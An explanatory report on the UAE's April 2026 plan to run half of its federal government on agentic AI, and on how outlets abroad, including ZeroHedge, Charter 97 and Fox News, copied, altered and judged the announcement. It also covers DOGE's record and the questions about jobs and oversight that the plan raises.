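# How the World's Media Received the UAE's Plan to Run Half Its Government on AI Agents

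## What did the UAE announce in April 2026?

On 23 April 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that half of its government would run on agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, instead of only answering questions. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's vice president and prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the plan in a statement after a Cabinet meeting he chaired and in a post on X. He said the UAE would be the first government in the world to operate at such a scale through autonomous systems.

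Newspapers, bloggers and analysts in other countries repeated, praised and doubted the UAE's claim during a regional war. Readers need to know what the UAE promised to judge these reactions, but the two official texts differ slightly.

### From website to agent

Residency renewal helps illustrate agentic AI. Most people who move to the UAE need a residence visa. Under the UAE Government's *General provisions for the residence visa*, a sponsored visa lasts one to three years, and applicants aged 18 or over must pass a medical test and security check, and apply for an Emirates ID card.

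A Dubai resident who renews a family member's residence permit on a website has to do the work themselves. *Residence renewal for family members of foreign residents*, from Dubai's General Directorate of Residency and Foreigners Affairs (GDRFA), lists the steps as logging in, searching for the right service and filling in the form. The resident also has to supply a photograph, a copy of the passport and, for an adult, proof of the medical examination.

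A better website can take over some of this. In February 2025 the GDRFA presented a platform named Salama, which officials said used AI. *Dubai reveals plan to enable visa renewals online in minutes* (Al Amir, 2025) reported that Salama recognises the user after login, shows how many days remain on each dependant's visa and takes the payment in the same place. The resident still has to open the platform and choose how long the renewal should run, and the medical screening still comes first.

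A chatbot changes how the resident finds the form. The UAE Government's *U-Ask* page describes the federal government's chatbot as built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The resident can ask in Arabic or English what a daughter's renewal requires, get an answer and follow a link to the right service, but still has to fill in the form.

An AI agent is a single system with tools and permission to act. Here the resident states the outcome and the system works through the steps. Varghese, in *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services*, took visa renewal as an example for readers of the Dubai newspaper Gulf News. The agent checks whether the resident is eligible, retrieves the existing records, flags any missing document, submits the application, pays the fee and sends updates. "The steps remain," Varghese wrote, "but they are no longer visible to the user." (The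 medical test will stay fairly visible.)

This example combines two jobs. Submitting an application for a resident is clerical work, and a mistake there will often only cause a delay. Deciding whether the resident may stay in the country is an exercise of state power. An agent could handle the paperwork and leave the decision to an official. Engineers call this having a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews or approves an AI system's decisions before they take effect. Or the agent could do both jobs without anyone in the office looking at the case.

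Three months after the announcement, the government of Ajman, another member of the federation, used agentic AI to renew a trade licence, according to The National's *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* (2026). The business owner gets a notice before the licence expires and goes to an assistant in the Ajman government's app. If the licence depends on a valid commercial lease, the system brings in the municipality, guides the owner through renewing the lease and then continues with the licence. Officials described the transaction as fully automated, but the system "requests approval" along the way. The newspaper did not report whose approval that was or whether anyone ever withheld it.

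Official definitions also leave the agent's degree of independence open. On its public portal, the UAE Government (2026) says agentic AI can decide which steps a task needs, but limits it to "authorised" actions, with human support "when needed". The official Arabic term literally means "assistant AI". The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan paired that term with the phrase "self-executing and self-leading" in *الإمارات تعيد رسم ملامح العمل الحكومي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), and Dubai officials used the same phrase in English in Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai's private sector*. The April announcement has the same tension between assisting people and acting independently.

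### The plan and the people in charge of it

The target was to run 50% of government "sectors, services, and operations" on AI agents within two years, by April 2028. The Cabinet statement, in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, placed the project under Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister who also chairs the Presidential Court. A taskforce led by Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, would drive the work under him. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* reports that five days later Sheikh Mohammed added artificial intelligence to the name of the ministerial council that Sheikh Mansour chairs.

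Ministries and federal bodies would adopt the technology in phases, with assessments of performance and impact before any wider rollout. All federal employees would receive training. (One passage of the statement describes this as training in *generative* AI, the broader family of systems that produce text and images, which is easier to teach than the redesign of a ministry around agents.)

The Cabinet also said that for two years it would assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the change, their speed in applying the new standards, their understanding of the technology and their mastery of AI tools. In his post on X, Sheikh Mohammed added "quality of implementation" to the criteria. Neither list includes the accuracy of an agent's decisions or the number of complaints about them. The assessments give ministers and directors general a strong reason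 to adopt agents quickly and some reason to overstate their progress.

At the same meeting, ministers approved several other measures that an agent would need. One policy makes digital records the official source of core data. Another requires government bodies to collect a piece of data once and then share it. In the visa example, the agent can retrieve a passport record only if the office that holds it gives it access. The ministers also dealt with more routine business, including aviation fuel made from waste and a conservation plan for ivory and rhinoceros.

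### Two texts, two promises

The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the full English post from X in *From the UAE* (2026), which makes it easy to compare with the Cabinet's version.

| | English post on X | Cabinet statement |
|---|---|---|
| The 50% target | Half of government "will run on Agentic AI" | A framework "aiming to transform 50%" of sectors and services |
| The "first" claim | First "to operate at this scale through autonomous systems" | First "to largely deploy Agentic AI models" |
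| What AI does | It "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time" | It can run a series of actions "without human intervention" |
| AI's part in decisions | To "accelerate decisions" | To "support decisions" |
| Whose performance counts | "Performance across government" | Ministers, directors general and entities |

"Will run on" is a forecast that will turn out true or false in 2028, while "aiming to transform" states a goal, which a government can miss without having said anything false. The "first" claim also varies in strength, between deploying agents and operating through autonomous systems. Operating through them is a much stronger claim because the ministry's work would then depend on them, whereas a ministry can deploy an agent that its staff mostly ignore.

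The Cabinet statement is only partly the cautious version, though. In it Sheikh Mohammed spoke of agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" and of models that act without human intervention, but a few words later he described AI as supporting decisions. The phrase about autonomous decision-making is part of the target itself, so the conflict remains even if the passage on human intervention describes what today's models can do in general and the passage on support describes the role the government intends for them. The statement does not settle whether an agent may refuse a visa or only recommend a refusal, and a journalist could accurately quote it in support of either reading.

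Part of the difference comes from language. Sheikh Mohammed also published a longer post in Arabic, and Emirates247's *50% of government services to run on AI in 2 years* (2026) provided an English translation the same afternoon. The translation closely follows the Cabinet statement, saying that the system "aims to transform" half of government and that AI acts without human intervention and supports decisions. It has no counterpart to "AI is no longer a tool", the line that opens the boldest passage of the English post. Most likely, the Cabinet statement renders the Arabic fairly faithfully, while someone wrote the shorter English post afresh for its readers. The difference need not have been deliberate, because short texts tend to lose their hedges. But people abroad who read only the English post saw the promise in its most confident form.

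The Arabic text, in translation, makes the bolder claim that the UAE will be the first in the world to turn its sectors and services over to self-executing models, with no qualification about scale. The English versions narrow the claim with "at this scale" and "largely," which leave room for other governments that already use some agents.

### What the Cabinet left out

The Cabinet did not define the 50%, which makes the target hard to check, because half of the government's sectors need not be half of its services or operations. Officials have since described the target in several ways. In June, Al Gergawi spoke of half of federal "operations, procedures and services", according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026). By September, the government's portal had turned the aim into a framework that "mandates" agentic AI in half of sectors,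 services and operations by 2028. In October, the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, described the target as half of federal services, Khalil (2026) reported in *عمر العلماء* for the newspaper Emarat Al Youm.

The deadline is also slightly unclear. Al Olama said the plan would be carried out over the coming two years, which, taken literally, moves the deadline from April to October 2028. As late as 27 November, when the government enlisted 17 partners for the project, Gokulan still gave the period as "within two years" in *UAE's next AI leap*. This may be just a habit of speech, but it matters for judging in the summer of 2028 whether the UAE has kept its word.

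The Cabinet expected the project to help reduce operating costs and boost productivity. It did not estimate the savings or give a budget for the agents.

The Cabinet also did not set out rules on appeal or liability. The agent in the visa example might misread a record and turn the family down. The statement does not specify where the resident could contest the refusal, or whether the ministry, the official in charge or the company that built the system would be liable for the error. Varghese asked in Gulf News where human intervention should remain and how anyone should review a decision that goes wrong. Al Olama gave a partial reply in October, when he described a federal "control tower" that logs what agents do and decide so that staff and other AI systems can audit them. Such a log would help establish what happened, but it would not give the family a right to a second hearing.

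This was a press statement, and few governments would put liability law into one, so officials may have considered the matter without mentioning it. But foreign reporters had nothing to quote on these points, and confident accounts of them, whether hopeful or alarmed, went beyond what the Cabinet had published.

### Which government?

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, among them Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah and Ajman. Each has its own ruler and administration, and a federal government with national ministries and agencies sits above them. The visa example shows this division. According to Emirates247's *UAE residence visa renewal guide*, Dubai residents deal with the GDRFA, while residents of the other six emirates deal with a federal authority for identity and citizenship. In Ajman, the emirate's own economic department handles trade licences.

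The 50% target applies to the federal government. An outsider could easily miss this, because both English texts state the target for "government" and use the word "federal" only later, in the passages on staff and (in the Cabinet's version) on the phased rollout. Al Gergawi's wording in June was clearer. The later training programme gives some idea of the scale, as it covers 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Half of the federal government is a lot to hand to software in two years, but it is much less than half of what public bodies in the UAE do.

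The emirates also have their own AI plans. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* noted on the day of the announcement that Abu Dhabi had already declared it would be the world's first AI-enabled government by 2027. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) describes a programme Dubai started in October to assess hundreds of possible uses of agents across 33 of its government bodies. Strictly, the emirates' own services, such as Ajman's trade licence, don't count towards the federal 50% target, though local papers tend to print the two together and news of the emirates' projects reads like progress towards it.

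### The steps the UAE cites

The Cabinet presented the plan as the continuation of 20 years of digital government. It listed online services and then mobile services, which *HH Sheikh Mohammed unveils plan to run 50% government services using AI* dates to 2010 and 2013. Next came UAE Pass, the digital identity the resident in the example can use to log in, and Government Services 2.0, a programme meant to offer people services before they ask for them. The Cabinet also said that in 2017 the UAE became the first country to appoint a minister of state for AI. The minister, Al Olama, still holds the post.

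Some of these steps matter more to the plan than others. An agent needs a shared digital identity system before it can act for anyone, and many governments would be glad to start with one. Appointing a minister shows little beyond early interest. Al Bayan cited as another sign of readiness a Microsoft estimate that 70.1% of the UAE's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. That figure measures residents' habits and has little to do with whether a ministry can safely let software decide a case.

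In 2024 the UAE merged the procedures for work permits and residency visas into a single platform, the Work Bundle. This may be the most useful precedent for the AI plan, though the Cabinet did not mention it. Khalil Khoori, an undersecretary at the labour ministry, said that procedures which had taken 20 to 30 days now took five, Al Amir reported. He credited the single platform and fewer documents, and did not mention AI. Faster visa renewals in 2028 would therefore not be enough to show that agents were the cause.

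## What did news outlets abroad report, and how did the story change on the way?

The story reached foreign newsrooms in two versions. One came from Sheikh Mohammed's English post on X, often through Khaleej Times, an English-language daily in Dubai. The other came from the Cabinet statement and the longer Arabic post, which closely match, and went out through the state news agency WAM and the newspaper Gulf News. The English post is bolder on the whole, but only the Cabinet's version contains the phrase "without human intervention", and some of the most dramatic reports abroad drew on it.

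### The first afternoon

Four outlets published the story within hours of one another on 23 April, which left little time to compare wordings. Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) went online at 3.40 pm, and Emirates247 published its translation of the Arabic fifteen minutes later. Sharjah 24's *UAE to deploy Agentic AI across 50% of government within 2 years* (2026), a WAM text, followed shortly before 6 pm, and Business Today's *World's first AI-run government?* (2026) appeared before midnight in India.

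The Khaleej Times article has ten paragraphs. The first six quote or paraphrase the English post. The last four repeat the Cabinet statement word for word without quotation marks, from the phased rollout to the appointment of an AI minister in 2017. The article includes no comment from anyone outside the government. Others could easily reuse it because it looked like finished reporting and had its own background section.

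Khaleej Times also left out the passage on AI acting without human intervention, the hope of lower operating costs and the plan to assess individual ministers. A foreign reporter who relied on the newspaper would have missed all three.

The Indian channel NewsX published a close copy the next day. Rawat (2026), in *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum announces 50% UAE government services*, kept the opening sentence of Khaleej Times almost intact but changed "Agentic AI" to "Artificial Intelligence". This removes most of the news, because "artificial intelligence" also covers the chatbot the UAE already had for explaining the visa renewal form. Rawat also wrote that in 2017 the UAE "became the country to appoint" a minister for AI, leaving out the word "first". These errors look like the work of paraphrasing software, though a rushed rewrite could also produce them.

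Another copy lost a whole sentence. In the original post, Sheikh Mohammed writes that "our principle remains constant", states the principle ("People come first"), and then sets the goal of a faster government. News Anarchist's *UAE to move 50% of government services to AI by 2028* (2026), a repost of an article from the American financial blog ZeroHedge, lacks the middle sentence, so the constant principle seems to be speed.

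### What reporters added

India's state broadcaster made the plan sound milder. News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) describes systems that will "execute routine tasks" and make decisions "with minimal human intervention". Neither "routine" nor "minimal" comes from the official texts. The milder description may well be a sensible forecast of what the agents will do, but Indian readers had no way to tell that the broadcaster, not the Cabinet, had added those words.

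The same report mentions Abu Dhabi's pledge to become a "fully AI-native government" by 2027. Abu Dhabi is both an emirate and the national capital, and journalists often use a capital's name to mean the country's government. A reader who took "Abu Dhabi" that way would think the UAE planned to convert its whole government by 2027, which contradicts the plan to convert half of it by 2028.

The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, was the most openly critical. Its article, *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents*, had a post on X as its only source. Two paragraphs summarised the post, and a third added the site's own objections that such systems still make errors, can amplify bias in their training data, and would face little oversight in a country "without democratic checks and with limited press freedom". It cited no expert for these objections. Because the site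 relied only on the post, it missed the Cabinet's promise to assess performance and impact before any wider rollout, the nearest thing to a safeguard in the announcement.

Foreign reporters took much of their English material from newspapers in the UAE, where journalists have little room to criticise the prime minister's projects. Reporters abroad who wanted a sceptical quotation on the first day therefore had to find their own source. Varghese's questions in Gulf News about reviewing wrong decisions were a mild exception to the uncritical local coverage.

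In the United States, Fox News published the longest of these reports on 3 May, ten days after the announcement, under the headline "United Arab Emirates plans AI-run government within two years". It ran in CyberGuy, a consumer-technology column by Kurt Knutsson. Knutsson asked whether the system, its developer or the agency using it would be responsible for a mistake, and raised concerns about privacy, bias and public trust. These are good questions, but he attributed the opposing views only to unnamed "critics", "some experts" and "supporters". He identified who would oversee the project but did not name Sheikh Mohammed, who had promised it.

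Knutsson gave the UAE the most credit for its preparations, writing that it had put "a detailed plan in place with clear expectations". The Cabinet had published a target, a deadline and some criteria for judging officials, but it had not defined the 50%.

The column then spread as Khaleej Times' article had. The American radio station WFMD republished it in full. In India, Punjab Kesari's *UAE Targets AI-Run Government in 2 Years* (2026) followed on 4 May and opens with Knutsson's points in the same order. Knutsson had called the plan one of the "most aggressive moves yet" in the global AI race, but Punjab Kesari wrote that it positioned the UAE as "a leader in the global AI race". The rewrite turned a description of how boldly the UAE was acting into a judgement of how well it was doing.

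Lebanon's Annahar instead made the plan sound more modest. Its *UAE launches new government system to accelerate AI driven transformation* (2026), also in English, cites a post on X but follows the longer Arabic text, which lists what AI models can now do. It omits the words about acting without human intervention and describes AI as a partner in "supporting" decisions. It also says twice that the change would keep the government in line with global trends or developments, which makes the plan sound like an effort to keep up, although Sheikh Mohammed presented it as a world first.

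### Through Russian and back into English

Searches found no report from Russian outlets such as RBC, TASS or Habr, so their reaction is unknown. The nearest evidence of how the story was worded in Russian comes from Belarus and Uzbekistan.

*UAE Head Announces Handing Over The Country's Governance To AI* (2026), published in English by the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97, cites Gulf News. The summary under its headline reads "For two years," which could be taken to mean that AI would govern the Emirates for a two-year term. The Russian phrase *за два года* means "in the space of two years", but a careless translator could easily render it as "for two years", so the story was probably translated into Russian and then back into English.

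The article is less dramatic than its headline. Its first sentence says the authorities "intend" to shift "up to 50%" of services and operations. This turns the Cabinet's target into a ceiling, which officials could meet by automating a tenth of the work.

Charter 97 also moved the most sensitive phrase in the announcement. In the Cabinet statement, Sheikh Mohammed said that today's AI models can run a series of actions without human intervention, and that AI would "support decisions". Charter 97 combined these claims, reporting him as saying that such systems can take part "in decision-making without human intervention".

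Darakchi's *Half of public administration in the UAE will be transferred*, from Uzbekistan, has almost the same sentence as Charter 97, with another change: it says the systems "will" do what Charter 97 says they are "capable of" doing. Over three texts, a remark about what the technology can do became a government commitment to leave people out of its decisions. The similarity suggests that one outlet drew on the other or that both used a common Russian source. Elsewhere in its statement, the Cabinet had spoken of agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making", so the final version is closer to the official position than the changes in wording suggest.

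Outlets attributed the claim about the project's size to different sources. Sheikh Mohammed told his employees that they would manage "the largest transformative government project". Charter 97 wrote that "the authorities expect" the programme to become one of the largest transformations of public administration in the world. Darakchi wrote that "experts consider" it to be one. Darakchi names no experts, and a rewrite probably turned the government's praise of its own project into the opinion of independent experts.

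Charter 97 did add a comment from one real person, Pavel Durov, who heads the messaging service Telegram. He had written under the post that the decision was "amazing" and that the UAE "is becoming invincible". The site did not mention that Telegram has its headquarters in Dubai.

Searches of Israeli, Romanian and French outlets, including Ynet, Digi24 and Le Figaro, found no report on the announcement, so the press reaction in those countries is also unknown.

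### Who vouched for the "first" claim?

Sheikh Mohammed wrote in his post that the plan was "making the UAE the first government globally to operate at this scale". Khaleej Times used nearly the same words without quotation marks, both in its article and under the headline. Anyone who copied the newspaper could then repeat the claim as fact. Inc. Arabia's *The UAE Aims To Become World's First Government To Run Half Its* also made the claim in its own voice, although its headline describes being first as an aim.

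Several outlets attributed the claim to the UAE's officials or leaders. Aaj TV's *UAE to run 50% of govt services on AI within two years*, from Pakistan, introduced it with "Officials said", and The Deep Dive's *UAE Announces Plan to Run Half Its Government on AI*, from Canada, used "its leadership says". *UAE Orders 50% of Government Operations to Run on Agentic AI*, from the cryptocurrency site BeInCrypto, went further and looked for rivals. It named projects in Estonia and Singapore but concluded that no other government had set a comparable scope or deadline.

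The most common treatment, though, was to leave the claim out.

| Outlet | The "first" claim | Whom it quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Khaleej Times | Stated as fact | Sheikh Mohammed |
| The Decoder | Attributed to the UAE | Sheikh Mohammed |
| News On AIR | Left out | Nobody |
| Fox News | Left out | Nobody |
| Annahar | Left out | Sheikh Mohammed, in paraphrase |
| Charter 97 | Left out | Sheikh Mohammed and Pavel Durov |
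| Darakchi | Left out | Sheikh Mohammed, in paraphrase |

The outlets that left out the claim may not have doubted it. News On AIR's report was only two paragraphs long, and Annahar may have found the claim uninteresting. Seven reports are also far too few to represent the world's press. Still, none of the seven reporters tested the claim or mentioned the war with Iran, and only one quoted a named person from outside the government.

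### How Dubai got into the headlines

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about harm or possible harm from AI. Its entry *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) lists a BeInCrypto article under the headline "Dubai Will be Run By AI Agents, Says UAE Government". The headline is wrong on three points. The plan was for the federal government, not Dubai's, it covered only half of the government's work, and no official had said that agents would be in charge. The article has a more accurate headline about the UAE on BeInCrypto's own site, so an editor may have corrected it, but the OECD still lists the old one.

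(The same list credits a headline to "The Guardian" without saying which newspaper of that name it means. It would be rash to count it as British coverage.)

The opening of ZeroHedge's article, as copied on News Anarchist, also attributes the step to Dubai. The confusion is understandable because Sheikh Mohammed is both prime minister of the federation and ruler of Dubai, and Khaleej Times called him "the Dubai Ruler" when it quoted his post. The English text of the federal Cabinet's statement is on the Dubai Media Office's website. On 4 May, the same office announced a separate programme to move the emirate's *private* sector to agentic AI, also within two years.

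A reader who thought the story was about Dubai would look in the wrong offices when checking on the plan's progress.

### Half of what?

The Cabinet promised to transform half of "sectors, services, and operations", but many headlines mentioned only services, starting with the UAE's own press. On 23 April, Khaleej Times and Emirates247 both referred only to "services" in their headlines, and The National opened its report by saying that AI agents would deliver half of government services. Al Amir's *UAE to move 50% of government services to AI within two years*, in Gulf News, also mentioned only services in its headline, though its first sentence named all three. News On AIR's headline matches the Gulf News one except that it uses "shift" instead of "move".

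In the example of the family renewing a visa, the renewal is a service, the checks officials carry out behind it are operations, and immigration as a whole might be a sector. "Half of services" therefore describes a plan that is more visible and easier to count, but smaller, because it leaves out most of what goes on inside a ministry.

Fox News and Business Today wrote of half of government or public-sector "operations", and Darakchi wrote of half of "public administration". Charter 97's headline referred to "the country's governance", which is much broader than anything a Cabinet could hand to software by redesigning procedures. None of the seven outlets in the table asked what the 50% would be a percentage of.

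Officials were also changing the wording, so it would be unfair to blame journalists for much of this. The shorthand from April's headlines became one of the government's own descriptions of its target. By 18 May, Dubai Media Office was quoting Sheikh Mohammed on "50% of its services and operations", without the sectors. In October, the minister for AI spoke to Khalil only about federal services.

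### "Run on" and "run by"

Sheikh Mohammed's post said that half of government would "run on" agentic AI, which could mean that officials stay in charge and depend on AI as a tool. Some outlets instead described AI as running the government. Aaj TV wrote that AI systems would run half of the government's sectors, services and operations, and The Decoder's headline had half the government "run by autonomous AI agents". Fox News, Punjab Kesari and Business Today used the phrase "AI-run government" in their headlines, which also omits "half", though Business Today added a question mark.

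Sheikh Mohammed had invited some of these changes with his own wording. His post describes a technology that "analyses, decides, executes", and calls it "our executive partner". In English, an executive can be someone who gives orders or someone who carries them out. Knutsson's column called the technology an "operational partner", which is tamer and possibly better.

Still, the headline's "run by" is fair only if agents may make decisions themselves, such as refusing a visa, and the Cabinet had left that open. In April nobody outside the government could know whether ministries would allow it, and perhaps nobody inside could either.

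Later official language tended to emphasise that people would stay in charge. In August the official Huda Al Hashimi used the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to the Indian news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* describes an assistant that can complete "permitted actions" for residents. By June, Emarat Al Youm was referring in Arabic to a national committee for "assistant" AI, the official term, which would have given headlines abroad a different tone if translated literally. But a slogan is weak evidence of how an office works, and the government's page also says that the systems will "make decisions".

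### From a goal to a fact

Media in the UAE dropped the Cabinet's hedge early. The Cabinet's statement described a framework "aiming to transform" half of government. The WAM text on Sharjah 24 called it a framework "to transform" half, and Al Amir said in Gulf News that the UAE "will transform" half. Reporters abroad who wrote "will" were often repeating what they had read, and the English post had also used the word.

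Headline grammar made it worse, because in English-language newspapers "UAE to run 50% of govt services on AI" can announce either an intention or a settled event, as "Rail fares to rise in March" does. Some outlets avoided the ambiguity by using a word that only fits a plan, such as "wants" (The Decoder), "plan" (The Deep Dive) or "targets" (Punjab Kesari). BeInCrypto used "orders", which is stronger than any of these and stronger than the Cabinet statement, but not absurd, since the government had just told its ministers it would grade them on the result.

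A few reports treated the work as already under way. Knutsson wrote that what stood out most was how quickly the plan was "moving from concept to execution". At the time, the Cabinet had created a taskforce but had not announced a working agent. Punjab Kesari ran a picture of an office in the UAE whose staff, according to the caption, were "working with advanced AI interfaces".

Such wording can outlast the news in records like the OECD's monitor. Its AI-written summary of the announcement describes agents that "will analyze data, make decisions, and execute tasks independently". The entry cites this autonomy as a reason to classify the plan as an AI hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The label is defensible for a plan of this size, but it rests on press accounts of what the systems would be able to do. A researcher who finds the entry in a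 few years may mistake the description for an assessment of real systems.

The deadline changed too. ANI's report of 10 August gives the usual two years, as does the summary under its headline on the Indian site New Kerala. But the page title, which search engines and browser tabs normally display, is "UAE Agentic AI: 50% Government Ops by 2026". Anyone who saw only that title would have expected AI agents to take over half of the government's work in less than five months.

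## Why did some commentators welcome it as a cure for government bloat?

Most outlets abroad reported the announcement without saying whether it was a good idea. In a 24 April article, ZeroHedge, an American financial and political site, enthusiastically welcomed the plan as a way to shrink the kind of bureaucracy that politicians had failed to shrink.

Daniel Ivandjiiski, a former hedge-fund trader, started ZeroHedge in 2009. Its in-house writers sign as "Tyler Durden", after the *Fight Club* character. The site leans towards the libertarian far right, has spent most of its existence predicting financial trouble and sometimes publishes conspiracy theories. It often writes about public debt and wasteful government, so the UAE's announcement suited an argument it was already making about government at home.

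### What ZeroHedge wrote

News Anarchist's repost of the article opens with "Finally a practical use of AI." The writer says Dubai is taking a big step into the future in a world "swimming in debt and overrun by government bloat and corruption", and calls the plan "arguably the best use of the new technology yet". The writer later adds that government employees, who are to be trained in AI, are in effect supposed to train their own replacements.

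The last paragraph of ZeroHedge's article is about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the 2025 US cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk. ZeroHedge wrote that DOGE came to "an abrupt halt last summer" because the "deep state" (officials who supposedly work in secret to frustrate elected leaders) would not give up its well-paid status quo. The article ends: "Perhaps AI will succeed where everyone else has failed."

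These remarks make up fewer than 150 of the article's roughly 750 words. About half the text repeats Khaleej Times' report nearly word for word, with American spelling. Almost a quarter matches Varghese's explainer in Gulf News, including an account of three phases, from online forms to systems that complete a task alone. The repost credits Khaleej Times but not Gulf News, though ZeroHedge's own page may have linked to it.

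Varghese ended with questions about oversight, but ZeroHedge has the paragraph on DOGE there instead. ZeroHedge relied on Khaleej Times and, like the newspaper, left out the Cabinet's hope of lower operating costs. It therefore praised the plan as a remedy for debt without the official statement that best supported its case. Sheikh Mohammed's English post does not mention debt, corruption or job cuts.

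ZeroHedge did not explain its reasoning at length, but its remarks imply that bureaucracies resist cuts because officials protect their own jobs. On this reasoning, handing the work to software would remove that resistance, so a government could become smaller and cheaper even where politicians have tried and failed to cut it.

### What happened to DOGE

ZeroHedge cites only DOGE as evidence that bureaucracies resist cuts. President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025. Musk had told a campaign rally that it could cut at least $2 trillion from federal spending, and later said $1 trillion. Its staff went into government agencies, ended contracts and pushed employees to leave.

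The US federal workforce turned out to be fairly easy to cut, as many employees chose to leave rather than fight to keep their posts. In an email headed "Fork in the Road", the government offered employees pay until September 2025 if they resigned. Nearly 140,000 accepted, and the workforce shrank by roughly 216,000 over the year, according to ABC News' *Federal government paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025* (2026).

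Spending was harder to reduce. ABC News reported that federal spending and the national debt had risen during Trump's second term. Most of the US federal budget goes on pensions, health care, defence and interest, so even a large cut in staff makes little difference to the total. The cut was also expensive at first, because the government paid an estimated $6.7 billion to people on the resignation scheme while they were not working. Some departments later rehired workers and contractors to fill gaps.

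DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, as Mion (2026), in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*, reported. It listed about half of that, $110 billion, on a web page called the Wall of Receipts, under contracts, grants and leases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the list. GAO's *DOGE WALL OF RECEIPTS* (2026) concludes that some of the estimates are wrong or lack supporting evidence:

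- For most of the contract savings, DOGE had not used its own stated method of calculation.
- For 96% of the grant savings, it had not given enough information for anyone to verify the method.
- Of the 264 leases on the list, 108 were already on their way to termination when DOGE began.

The auditors found potential savings in some of the contracts they reviewed, so the true savings are probably above zero, but nobody outside DOGE can say how large they are.

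DOGE's end date depends on what counts as ending. ZeroHedge's "last summer" best fits Musk's departure from Washington on 30 May 2025. In November, Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, said of DOGE "That doesn't exist", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025). A month later, two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that it was still active. It formally closed on 4 July 2026, the date set in the order, more than two months after ZeroHedge wrote about it in the past tense.

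ZeroHedge blamed the officials for all this. Some of them surely resisted, but DOGE also had two problems that an AI agent would not have helped with. Federal judges ruled several of its actions unlawful, and Musk and Trump fell out in public over a spending bill.

DOGE was also partly a software project. Trump built it out of the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists, and its official purpose was to modernise federal technology and raise productivity. So ZeroHedge's contrast between politics that failed and technology that might succeed is less clear than it looks.

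### Does software have a stake in its post?

ZeroHedge is right in the narrow sense that an AI agent that renews visas draws no salary and will not lobby a minister to keep its office open. But the people who sell, buy and run the agent all have interests of their own.

A ministry that depends on an AI supplier may find it as hard to drop as a department full of clerks, and suppliers want their contracts renewed. Presight, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, says it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government. Its chief executive, Thomas Pramotedham, was among those who told The National how much agents could do for the state. He may be right, but his company also has an interest in keeping its government work. In the US, DOGE listed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for IT services at more than 700 military hospitals and clinics, but GAO found that nobody had ended or reduced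 the contract. The hospitals' reliance on their computers may be one reason, though this is only one case.

Ministers in the UAE also have a reason to buy more agents than they need, because the Cabinet grades them on speed. Agents cost money before they save any. The emirate of Abu Dhabi is investing $3.5 billion in its own AI-run services, according to *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026). Without a budget for the federal plan, nobody outside the government can work out how many years of savings would pay for it.

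ZeroHedge may have a better case on corruption, which it mentions twice but does not discuss. A clerk who can delay a permit can ask for a bribe to speed it up, but an AI agent has no use for money. This would help most in countries where petty bribery is common. But officials could still take bribes over government contracts, and a large automation programme creates many such contracts.

A libertarian might also consider what the agents do. The National reported that UAE officials had used them for tax audits, as well as for technical support and procurement. A tax office that audits more companies with fewer people is more efficient, but those companies may not feel that the government has shrunk.

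### Would anyone lose their job?

DOGE cut workers but left most of their work in place, which helps explain why some departments had to rehire. The UAE plans to change the work first. If an agent really can renew a residence visa, the visa office can cut some clerks without creating a backlog. DOGE's record supports this argument for automation, which is stronger than the one ZeroHedge made.

Politicians would still have to decide what happens to the clerks. Suppose a visa office employs 100 people and agents start to do half of their work. If the government retrains the 50 people it no longer needs there and keeps them on, its wage bill stays the same and it has to pay for the agents as well. It saves money only if it cuts posts, leaves them empty when people retire, or handles more visas without hiring. Residents would save time in any case, but that saving would not appear in the government's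 accounts.

So far the UAE has announced retraining and no job cuts. An editorial in The National (2026) described a planned training platform that would fit lessons to each employee's role and skill level. A government that meant to dismiss most of these people soon would have little reason to train them. But the Cabinet has not promised to keep every post, and the lower operating costs it hopes for may require cutting some.

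ZeroHedge's joke about replacements has some truth in it. Before a ministry can hand a procedure to an agent, the employees who do it now have to explain how it works, including the exceptions that no manual covers. Taking a course in generative AI doesn't itself make them redundant, though, because it teaches them to use a tool.

The experts The National interviewed disagreed about how far this would go. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, expected agents to be able to do anything a person does with a keyboard and mouse "within a year or two". For example, he said a chain of agents might prepare a policy brief for a minister in 20 minutes instead of a day. He said people would still have a role in making policy.

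Nikhil D'Souza, who manages a human-resources company in Dubai, expected AI to change jobs more than remove them, with employees increasingly supervising and checking AI systems instead of doing routine administration. He thought sensitive decisions would still need human oversight, and warned against relying on automation in cases that call for empathy. Raymond Khoury, a consultant at Arthur D. Little in Dubai, also wanted people to keep a larger role in some tasks, so that the public would trust the rest.

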